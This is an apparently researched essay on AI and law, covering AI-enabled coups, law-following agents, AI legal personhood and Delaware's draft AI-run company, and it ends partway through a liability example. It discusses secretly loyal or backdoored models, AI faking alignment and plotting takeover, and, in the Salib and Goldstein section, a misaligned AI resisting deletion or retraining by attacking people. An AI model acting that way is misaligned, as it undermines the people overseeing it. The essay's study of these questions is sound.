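On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got in anyway and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively. A country that replaced such soldiers and police with obedient AI would lose this protection.

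In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without needing many people to cooperate. They describe three dangers. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that remains when other organisations adopt it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

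Designing AI agents to follow the law mainly addresses open loyalty. A secretly loyal model might obey the law in every test until its real master called on it, so outsiders would have to examine how the developer trained it. Exclusive access requires a different remedy, such as giving legislators, courts and rival agencies access to comparable systems.

The number of people needed to carry out an unlawful plan matters as well as their honesty. Suppose a plan needs 50 officials and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose 50 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model has a 5% chance of refusing. If the copies all respond in the same way, the chance that they all obey is 95%. Real officials influence each other, so 8% is too low, but the difference would still be large. The same uniformity could help if the design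 worked, because every copy would refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about less dramatic abuses. They imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a note that stops the prisoner's medicine, causing permanent damage to their eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI warden did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the AI is not a "person" under that law, the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived. An AI warden also lacks the fear of lawsuits that may make human officials behave better.

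Governments could avoid these problems by not using AI agents, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would always be wise. The public would miss out on better services, and officials may need trustworthy AI to monitor other AI systems. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving agents public power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed to break it.

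### Who decides what is lawful

Suppose the order to delete records comes from a minister, and the ministry's lawyers have written that it is legal. If the agent always accepts their opinion, the minister can get almost anything approved by appointing lawyers who will agree. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that waterboarding prisoners was not torture, and the department withdrew its main opinion on torture two years later. In February 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees. An agent that followed the same rule would offer little protection against an unlawful order from the president.

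The agent could instead predict what a court would decide, an approach the 2025 workshop discussed. This works best when judges have ruled on many similar cases, but attempts to seize power tend to raise new questions. Judges also disagree about how closely to follow a statute's wording, so whoever trains the agent would have to choose a method of interpretation. A private developer that makes this choice gains a veto over an elected government, but if the government makes it, the agent may learn whichever reading suits the people in office.

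A legislature could list clearly unlawful orders that a government's AI agents must always refuse, such as detaining legislators to prevent a vote, and require the agents to refer doubtful orders to a judge or an inspector whom the minister cannot dismiss. Armies already make a similar distinction, since soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order but generally presume that other orders are lawful. Referring doubtful orders would cause delays, so the legislature might let agents carry out urgent ones without waiting for a decision if people could reverse the effects.

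The government could still retrain the agent or buy a more obedient one. Auditors who report to the legislature would need to check which model each ministry was running. Retraining takes engineers, who could refuse or warn the public, but the government could replace a few engineers more easily than an army.

A tyrant may also change the law. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and an agent that always followed the law might have obeyed them. Kolt and colleagues insist that AI systems should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and suggest international human rights law as a possible guide. They also warn that agents free to choose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law. Giving an agent a short, public list of atrocities it must never take part in seems safer than giving it general moral discretion, although the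 list would not cover many unjust laws.

### Laws written for people

An agent that always obeyed the law could still do a lot of harm, because legislators wrote existing laws for people. Many crimes require a guilty mind, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would do. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer people's intentions from outside evidence. A court could do the same with an agent by looking at its instructions, the information it had and its written reasoning. Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence as models solve more problems without it. Where intent remains unclear, legislators could define offences for AI agents that depend only on the act and its foreseeable result.

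In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) objects more broadly that autonomous AI is neither legal nor illegal, because it is not a legal person and sanctions do not motivate it. Veitch is probably right that threatening an AI agent with a fine would achieve little. But law-following AI relies on design rather than threats, and the people who design and use the agent can still be fined. The objection is stronger for an agent that has escaped, since nobody may be able to redesign it.

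Harm can also come from many lawful acts together. Kolt warns that billions of AI agents could make rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive in combination. Bank runs work this way. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank lawfully withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next. Agents watching the same news could empty a bank in minutes. Similarly, in simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. Competition law mostly forbids agreements between companies, so it may not cover this behavior. Making each agent more obedient would not help in either case, so regulators would need rules for the whole system, such as pausing withdrawals when they exceed a certain rate.

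Capable agents may also find gaps in the law faster than legislatures can close them. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people might never notice. Important gaps can go unnoticed for years. In 2017 and 2018, more than a dozen Australian politicians lost or gave up their seats because they had overlooked a constitutional rule against dual citizenship.

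One way to keep AI agents from exploiting loopholes is to train them to respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. British courts already hold taxpayers to a similar standard, since they can cancel the benefit of an abusive tax scheme even if it follows the letter of the rules. But the purpose of a law is often disputed, and it is hard to test whether an agent respects it or has only learned to look as if it does. Governments can also use AI to search draft laws for loopholes before passing them. This would help with new laws, but a legislature that takes a year to amend an old one will still fall behind an agent that finds a new loophole every day.

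Kolt and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because the law has long governed corporations and governments, which can also do things no individual can. Kolt calls the law's record with them "mixed". Corporations also act through people, who need time to confer and can be imprisoned, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

AI systems may come to influence the laws that bind them, as corporations do when they lobby for weaker rules. Anthropic says several Claude models helped write Claude's constitution, and governments have begun to draft laws with AI. Kolt gives the example of an agent that writes lenient cryptocurrency rules to make its own transactions easier. It could then obey those rules perfectly. If one model drafted a law, advised the ministry that enforced it and ran the agents that had to follow it, a bias in that model could have a similar effect without any such motive.

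Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving consequential legal decisions to people. Legislators could also require drafters to disclose which model they used, then have people and a different developer's model check for clauses that favour AI systems or their makers. The second model might share the first one's bias, because developers train on much of the same text.

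## Whether AI systems should be legal persons

Legislators can impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. Some scholars want to go further and make AI systems legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Some of their reasons are practical and concern the benefits to everyone else, such as an AI system having money to pay for the harm it causes. Others are moral and concern the AI system itself, which might be able to suffer or might matter for its own sake in some other way.

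*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls these the instrumental and inherent rationales. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) explains that they can support different conclusions. Companies are legal persons although they have no feelings, and animals may deserve moral consideration although they cannot sign a contract. Proof that AI systems are not conscious would therefore not settle whether they should have bank accounts, and a good reason to give them bank accounts would not make it wrong to switch them off.

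### Four possible statuses

A legislature has roughly four options:

| Status | What the AI system could do | Its duties | Who pays for harm | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Nothing in its own name | None, unless a law adds them | Its developer, owner or user | A delivery van |
| Limited capacity to act for others | Make contracts that bind the person it works for | To stay within its authority | Mainly the person it works for | A shop assistant too young to sign a lease |
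| Juristic person | Own property, make contracts and sue | To keep contracts, pay taxes and pay damages | The AI system, up to what it owns | A limited company |
| Person in its own right | All of this, with basic rights such as continued existence, and perhaps free speech and a vote | Those of an adult, possibly including criminal responsibility | The AI system | A human being |

AI systems are property everywhere the law has ruled on their status, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). But they can already do some of an agent's work. Under America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a bakery's software can agree to buy flour and the bakery has to pay, even if nobody there read the order. Chesterman compares the software to a pen, since a writer is bound even by slips of the pen. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced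 AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that such software is legally the reverse of a child, who has rights but generally cannot make contracts.

The biggest step would be to recognise AI systems as persons in their own right, rather than as juristic persons. Alexander and colleagues explain that the law creates juristic persons, such as companies, but merely recognises human beings, who exist independently of it. A legislature can abolish a type of company when it stops being useful, but it could not do the same to AI systems that it had recognised as persons in their own right. The rivers that some countries have made legal persons are juristic persons, like companies, because the legal person is really a group of people who act for the river.

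Legislators can also grant AI systems some parts of legal personhood without others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart to solve particular problems. For example, a state could let people sue an AI system without letting the system own land.

### "Electronic persons" and the liability shield

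In 1992, the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for somebody else. One objection was that an AI could not compensate anyone if it mismanaged the fund, and Solum replied that it could be insured. Solum considered constitutional rights separately, and thought people would have good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved like one and science showed that its behaviour came from processes similar to those in a human mind.

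The idea reached mainstream politics in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that no existing model of legal personhood fitted robots, because treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, and companies and trusts depend on people to run them. The Commission did not propose the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

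Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that companies could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose a taxi firm makes each of its driverless cars a legal person that owns $50,000. If a car causes $2 million of harm, the victim can collect $50,000 from the car and nothing from the firm that chose to put it on the road.

Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which 22 countries and the European Economic Community had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled that the members did not have to pay the council's debts, because it was a separate legal person. The creditors later settled for part of what they were owed.

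The main weakness of legal personhood as a way to compensate victims is that it helps only if the AI system has money that the law could not require a person or company to provide. If a legislature required each self-driving taxi to carry $2 million of insurance, for example, the taxi company would buy it, and the law could require that without making the car a person.

Companies may also want the protections of personhood without the duties. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the chatbot company Character.AI defended itself in a lawsuit brought by a mother whose fourteen-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. The company relied on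 its users' rights, but it would have had another defence if the chatbot had free speech rights of its own.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for economic rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a different practical argument, that economic rights could give AI systems a reason not to attack people. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, accept that banning dangerous AI might be wise if feasible, and ask what the law could do if such AI appears anyway. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

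They consider a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals people do not want. It can anticipate what others will do, and it has some chance of defeating humanity, but not a certain one. Under current law, its developer owns it and can delete or retrain it. The developer has good reason to do so, since a model that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI system has a reason to resist, because deletion or retraining would prevent it from achieving its current goals. Governments would back the developer, so the AI system would have to disable them too.

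Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game. The numbers are invented and stand for how much each side gets of what it wants:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

An attack here is meant to be permanent because a smaller one would invite retaliation. People attack by deleting, retraining or completely controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by disempowering or destroying people.

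If the AI expects people to leave it alone, attacking gets it 5,000 instead of 3,000. If it expects them to attack, attacking gets it 1,000 instead of 0. The AI does better by attacking either way, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening to punish the AI would not change its choice, since it already expects people to delete it. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the outcomes have certain values for each side. For example, the law could let people exploit the AI but require them to treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, which leaves 3,500 for people. The AI would then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and people would prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which is worth 3,000 to them. But if a one-sided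 attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. The AI would still need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so no division would satisfy both.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose three economic rights, all of which companies already have:

- **Contract:** The AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes, and sue if the buyer did not deliver.
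- **Property:** The AI could keep what it earned. Otherwise its developer could take the computing time away again.
- **Compensation for harm:** The AI could sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Otherwise people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

The two sides could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because if either broke it there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small bargains, however, and both sides gain from each one. In the model, an exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking:

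| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | AI 0; people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

An AI that expects people to keep trading now does best by trading too, and the same is true for people.

### Whether trade would keep the peace

These rights make peace possible in the model but do not guarantee it. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. If trade were worth 6,000 in total to each side, the AI should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If trade were worth 10,000, it should trade if it thinks the chance is below 83%. People would have to convince the AI that they would respect its rights for a long time, even though a parliament could repeal those rights a year after granting them.

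The AI also has to care about the distant future. The model counts a gain from the 1,667th exchange as fully as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that giving less weight to later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this holds only if the AI is very patient. Suppose there is some chance, *q*, after each exchange that trade will end for good:

- Average number of exchanges: 1 ÷ *q*
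- Expected gain from trading: 3 ÷ *q*
- Trading beats a one-sided attack if 3 ÷ *q* is more than 5,000, so *q* must be below 0.06%

With one exchange a week, the AI would have to believe that the chance of trade ending was below about 3% a year. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a few years would not believe this. More valuable exchanges would make this condition easier to meet, but developers have so far replaced their models often.

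Trade cannot satisfy every goal, either. An AI whose goal is to cover the planet with computers can buy land only until people stop selling. The model also treats all AI systems as one player, but a thousand of them might trade while another attacks.

Courts could enforce ordinary contracts more easily against an AI that owns property than against one that owns nothing. If an AI took payment for a vaccine design and delivered nonsense, a judge could order its bank to refund the buyer. But the judge would have to know which copy of the AI had signed the contract, and the AI might have moved its money abroad. A court order against an AI strong enough to threaten humanity would work only if the police could carry it out. Courts can therefore deter cheating in small bargains, but deterring a war would have to depend on the AI's own interest in future trade.

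That interest lasts only as long as people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which is better than people at everything. It might still pay people to maintain its servers, because any chips it used to steer a repair robot could not be used to find primes at the same time.

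This works if the AI is short of chips, which people do not need to survive. But if it is short of electricity, which people also use, Salib and Goldstein concede that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

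The evidence from human conflicts that trade promotes peace is encouraging but limited. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. This evidence is also all about people, who cannot copy themselves and who rarely outgrow their trading partners as fast as an AI might.

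Finally, these rights could make it harder for people to keep control. If an AI could sue over being retrained, a developer that found a dangerous goal in its model might have to pay for removing it. If the AI could not sue, it would still have the fear that the first table is based on. *Against Coercion*, a paper from November 2026, accepts the loss of control. It argues that AI systems denied rights will fake agreement with human values and secretly plot a takeover, so they need legal personhood and protection from any interference they have not consented to. But an AI with a dangerous goal is the least likely to consent to losing it, so this protection would be most likely to block retraining when people most need to do it.

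### The case against personhood in *The Rights Monster*

Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that making today's most advanced AI systems legal persons would be unjustified and disastrous. They answer the moral arguments for doing so by considering AI systems as persons in their own right, and the practical arguments by considering them as juristic persons.

They hold that an entity morally deserves human-like rights only if it is conscious, meaning it has experiences. They do not rule out conscious AI but think the design of current neural networks makes it unlikely. Hoel has argued separately that consciousness requires continual learning, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

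It is hard to be confident about whether AI systems are conscious. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, acknowledges that there are hundreds of theories of consciousness and no consensus on which is right. Hoel also cites recent modelling in which the estimated chance that an AI system is conscious ranged from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. Opponents can reply that even a 1% chance is a lot if it applies to millions of systems.

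*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes the dilemma that arises when it is unclear whether an AI system is a person. If people deny full rights to systems that are persons, they may do them terrible wrongs, but if they grant full rights to systems that are not, they may sacrifice human interests for something that has no interests.

Most respondents in two surveys opposed rights or similar protections for AI. In a survey of people who work on AI and language technology, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 42% strongly rejected the idea that AI models will ever need protections like human rights. Another 17% rejected it less strongly, and 21% were neutral. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll of registered American voters in which 77% wanted AI always to be treated as a tool and 11% thought advanced systems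 should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. These results suggest that a legislature would struggle to win support for AI personhood, though they cannot show whether an AI is conscious.

Hoel and Aguirre add that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, a problem that gets worse when AI systems work in swarms. It is unclear whether the person would be the model's weights, each running copy or each conversation. If every copy were a person with a vote, whoever paid for the servers could win elections. A large developer could run as many copies as Estonia has eligible voters, which is just under a million.

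Defenders of economic rights have a good reply to this, which is that companies multiply easily too. Delaware has more than two million registered business entities, about twice its number of residents, and none of these entities votes in state elections. A legislature could likewise let AI systems own property without letting them vote. But AI systems might later gain more rights. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, points out that law develops by analogy, and American companies have already won some free speech rights. Critics are also no longer the only people who discuss votes for AI systems, because Salib and Goldstein have since co-written an article called *AI Suffrage for Human Flourishing*.

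### Companies with nobody in charge

The argument about consciousness does not apply to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because companies are legal persons without being conscious. Hoel and Aguirre raise a practical objection that does apply. They fear that AI systems operating as juristic persons would take power away from people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Brakel quotes, similarly warns of "corporations without humans" that would lobby politicians and sue people.

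This could happen without an attack or any broken contracts. Suppose AI-run companies start with 1% of a country's wealth and grow by 20% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. After about 30 years, the companies would own half the country's wealth. In Salib and Goldstein's model, those 30 years would be a success, because both sides kept getting richer. But by then AI systems might own people's homes and newspapers and pay for their politicians' campaigns. Taxes and limits on ownership could slow this, if legislators passed them before the companies became powerful enough to block them.

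Existing law may already allow AI systems to control companies. Brensing recounts that in 2016 Shawn Bayern showed how an AI system could in theory control an American limited liability company, because the rules for setting one up do not explicitly require a human. Lynn LoPucki replied in 2017 that such companies could help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and called for reforms to prevent them.

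Hoel and Aguirre make four recommendations:

1. Avoid the slippery slope towards AI personhood.
2. Build AI that is not conscious.
3. Keep natural persons, meaning human beings, in control.
4. Require registration and readable decisions.

Registration and readable decisions are useful whatever one thinks about consciousness. Registration would help victims in the same way as the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed. Making decisions readable will get harder as models' reasoning becomes less visible. Avoiding the slope is reasonable advice for current systems, but refusing to reconsider would be hard to defend if scientists found good evidence that an AI could suffer.

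Hoel's own paper develops the second recommendation by suggesting that neural networks be designed so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to them. One approach is to make them more like a giant lookup table, which finds the input on a list and returns the answer beside it. Almost no theory implies that a lookup table is conscious, because it does almost nothing between receiving the input and returning the answer. Developers could delete or retrain a network designed this way without wondering whether they were hurting it, and nobody would have a moral reason to give it rights.

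Hoel also expects an AI that knows it is not conscious to accept shutdown more readily, because it would have no interests of its own to defend. This is less convincing, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything, and the AI in Salib and Goldstein's model resists shutdown in order to achieve its goal. Hoel accepts that other safety problems would remain. Non-conscious AI would remove a moral objection to controlling AI systems, but people would still have to work out how to control them.

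### Between property and personhood

Some proposals would let an AI system handle money without making it a full legal person. Chesterman says some scholars have looked to Roman law, under which a master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The fund legally belonged to the master, and the slave's creditors could claim up to its value. Similarly, a bakery could give its AI purchasing agent an account with $20,000 in it, and suppliers would know how much they could recover if the agent ordered too much flour.

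However, the bakery could keep the account small and let suppliers bear the rest of the loss. Roman law partly solved this by letting creditors claim more if the master had authorised the deal or profited from it, and a modern version would need similar exceptions. Borrowing from the law of slavery is uncomfortable, and Chesterman warns that comparing AI to oppressed people can trivialise the history of human rights. But a legislature could adopt the limited fund without making that comparison.

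Brensing, who works for the AGI Rights Project, would use company law instead. An AI system would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, and a holding company controlled by people would own that company and bear ultimate liability. This arrangement fits within existing law, and people could reverse it. Its weakness is that the AI may be more capable than the people overseeing it. If people at the holding company approved whatever the AI proposed, they would have no real control. They would need the power and the expertise to reject its plans.

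Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could recognize AI systems as legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Strengthening existing rules on liability and oversight would do more to hold people accountable.

Alexander and colleagues think the law should make sense as a whole, and they worry that in the longer term, as some AI systems become more autonomous and human-like, it will become harder to keep calling them objects. People may want to marry their companion robots or leave them money, and nobody can marry an object or leave it money. They tentatively favour recognising at least some future systems as persons in their own right, because a company-style status would create new inconsistencies.

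The argument has some force, but judges and legislators are good at making exceptions. Every American state lets people leave money in trust for the care of a pet, although the pet is still property. Legislators could allow similar trusts for robots. Marriage would be harder to accommodate, but a state could refuse to recognise marriages to robots, as it does with marriages to pets. A few awkward exceptions would be a smaller problem than giving rights to systems that nobody could correct or stop.

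### Rights with an off switch

People might still be able to stop an AI system that had full legal personhood. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) examines how American law balances rights against each other. It concludes that an AI could have a right to continued existence and still have a mandatory off switch, as long as the switch suspends the system and saves its weights and state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension would resemble quarantine, in which health officials confine someone who has a dangerous infection but has done nothing wrong.

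This would protect people's ability to stop an AI better than their ability to correct it. If investigators found a dangerous goal in a suspended system, they might need its consent to retrain it, and without it the system could stay in storage indefinitely. An AI that cared only about achieving its goal would also have nearly as much reason to resist suspension as deletion. Alexander and Simon neither advocate nor oppose building such systems, and they describe their work as a plan B for anyone who would prefer a ban.

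Legislators who take the moral question seriously could start by protecting AI systems without making them legal persons. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) asks whether some AI systems that are not persons should have legal protections, as animals do. Animal cruelty laws protect a dog without letting it own property. A similar law for AI might require developers to store a retired model's weights instead of deleting them, as Anthropic has promised to do for its publicly released models. Developers would have to guard the stored weights against theft, but they could still switch off any model at any time.

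## State bans on AI personhood and Delaware's plan for AI-run companies

Four American states have banned AI personhood, while Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is considering a new type of company that an AI agent would run. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because the bans concern whether an AI system can be a legal person, while Delaware's plan would let one manage a legal person that somebody else owns.

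### What the bans change

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to exclude AI from personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho enacted the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee now has a similar law.

Idaho's law provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". AI was almost an afterthought in the bill, which predated ChatGPT, and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights.

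These laws took nothing away from AI systems, because no state had treated them as persons. Their main effect is to limit judges, who can otherwise develop the law case by case. In June 2022, for example, two of the seven judges on New York's highest court, two short of a majority, wanted to let an elephant named Happy challenge her confinement in the Bronx Zoo through a procedure meant for people. Idaho's law prevents a state judge from making a similar ruling for an AI system. A state law cannot stop a federal court from finding that the US Constitution protects an AI system, but no court has come close to doing so.

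Recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further. They would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar them from, among other things, marrying, owning property, holding corporate office and bearing responsibility for harm. None of the three had become law by September 2026. The rule on responsibility would stop a company from claiming that its chatbot, rather than the company, is liable to a victim. The rule on corporate office would stop a company from appointing an AI system as a director or chief executive.

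Many sponsors give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and told reporters that a talking donkey would still not be human. That is a reason to deny AI systems human rights, which a legislature has the power to do. It does not show that AI systems feel nothing, and a vote cannot make that true. Legislators can at least look at the evidence first. The British government commissioned a review of more than 300 studies before Parliament extended an animal welfare law to octopuses and crabs in 2022.

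*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel's bill would also prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. For example, a manager whose AI agent filed false insurance claims could not escape liability by arguing that the agent committed the fraud. California already blocks the equivalent argument in civil cases. Prosecutors in Kentucky would usually still have to prove that the manager knew about the false claims.

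### Whether the bans are premature

The AI Frontiers article says today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but it calls the bans premature because some limited legal status might later help hold AI agents to account, and because scientists still disagree about whether AI could be conscious. It argues for narrower laws, such as a ban on AI systems voting or marrying people, along with expert committees and small trials of different kinds of legal status.

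Its warning that the bans could lock in a mistake is not very convincing. The bans are ordinary statutes, and a legislature that wanted to let AI systems hold bank accounts could change the ban in the same bill. The bans do prevent judges from acting before legislators, but a decision this important probably belongs with elected legislators.

A better objection is that some of the bills are too broad. Wisconsin's would have denied AI systems legal responsibilities as well as rights. This would have ruled out the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to give AI agents a duty to obey the law without giving them any rights. A state could avoid this problem by denying AI systems only the rights.

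### How Delaware's AI company would work

Delaware's plan began with a 2025 resolution of its legislature. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then set up a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can relax some of its rules. This led to the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

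Only an entity organised under Delaware law could apply to join the sandbox. If admitted, it would form an AIC and become its single member, or owner. Individuals could not apply directly, but this excludes few people, since anyone can set up a Delaware company within days. The applicant would have to swear that it could shut down its AI agent, and describe its emergency measures. The draft does not require a drill to prove that they work.

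A committee with ten voting members would decide on applications, normally within 30 days. The members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's chief justice, or their deputies. The committee could exempt applicants from particular state rules if the agency that enforces those rules agreed, but criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply.

The AI agent would manage the business "without routine human supervision" and would have to record everything it did. The business could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could, but did not think a company would try.

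The member could retrain or replace the agent, inspect every record and dissolve the company. If the agent stopped working, the member would have to run the business itself and find a new agent within 30 days. Only the member could start a lawsuit in the company's name, whereas *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says the company could sue at the agent's direction. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a firm that sells AI compliance software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

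The agent itself would own nothing. The draft counts it as a "person" only in its role as manager, so that rules written for human managers can apply to it.

### When the agent's acts bind the company

The draft makes the AI manager a legal agent of the company, so its contracts would generally bind the company as a human manager's would. The draft also presumes that the AI knows any fact it holds or can work out, and that it intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. A victim would therefore not have to prove what was happening inside the model, although the company could try to rebut these presumptions.

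The draft is less clear about what happens when the agent goes beyond its job. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, objects that keeping a log, holding enough capital and warning trading partners do not determine whether a particular contract binds the company. Suppose an AIC's stated purpose is to sell flour, and its agent orders $300,000 of wine. Under ordinary agency law, the wine merchant could win by showing that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. But the draft treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in the company's public filings, including its purpose. The AIC could therefore argue that the merchant should have known the order fell outside that purpose, and the draft does not settle who would win.

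### Money, warnings and time limits

Limited liability means that a company's owners normally don't have to pay its debts. The draft gives the member of an AIC this protection but requires it to keep the company "adequately capitalized", which has five parts:

1. The company can continue as a going concern.
2. It has enough capital for its kind of business.
3. It can pay its debts when they fall due.
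4. Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount.
5. It holds at least that minimum in cash or safe short-term investments.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft does not suggest a figure.

If the AIC had too little capital when it caused harm, the member would lose part of its protection, and victims could argue that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. Even if the AIC had enough capital, the member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of the law, or if it allowed business that it should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. The draft's definition of "willful" includes cases where someone should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The member would also remain responsible for its own conduct, such as ignoring a warning that the AI agent was dangerous.

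Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test will end and how to complain. It could run tests only with other entities, not with individuals. But an AI agent can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it, as Hugging Face found, and those people would not receive the disclosures.

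The Secretary of State could suspend or dissolve an AIC immediately on reasonable grounds, including a suspected crime or harm to Delaware's residents. The member could appeal to the committee, but the draft excludes the usual court review of official decisions. The Secretary's power would be faster and clearer than any that federal officials have over AI models, but dissolving a company does not stop its software. If the agent had copied itself to a server abroad, Delaware would still need the member or the hosting company to find it.

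The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test would have to finish within 24 months of registration. An AIC that registered a year after the sandbox opened would therefore get at most 18 months. The act would expire three years after it became law unless legislators extended it.

### Who pays for $5 million of damage

Suppose a Delaware bakery company with $20 million forms an AIC to sell flour to other bakeries. The AIC has $1 million in cash and no debts. Its agent sends out flour contaminated with nuts, and the customers spend $5 million recalling their bread. Nobody at the parent company knew about the contamination or had been careless. Assume the AIC is legally responsible and has no insurance.

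1. The AIC pays its $1 million, which leaves $4 million unpaid.
2. The victims look for an exception to the shield. There was no fraud, and selling flour was the AIC's purpose. They could argue that $1 million was never enough for a food business. If a court agreed, they could try to show that the AIC was the parent's instrument or agent.
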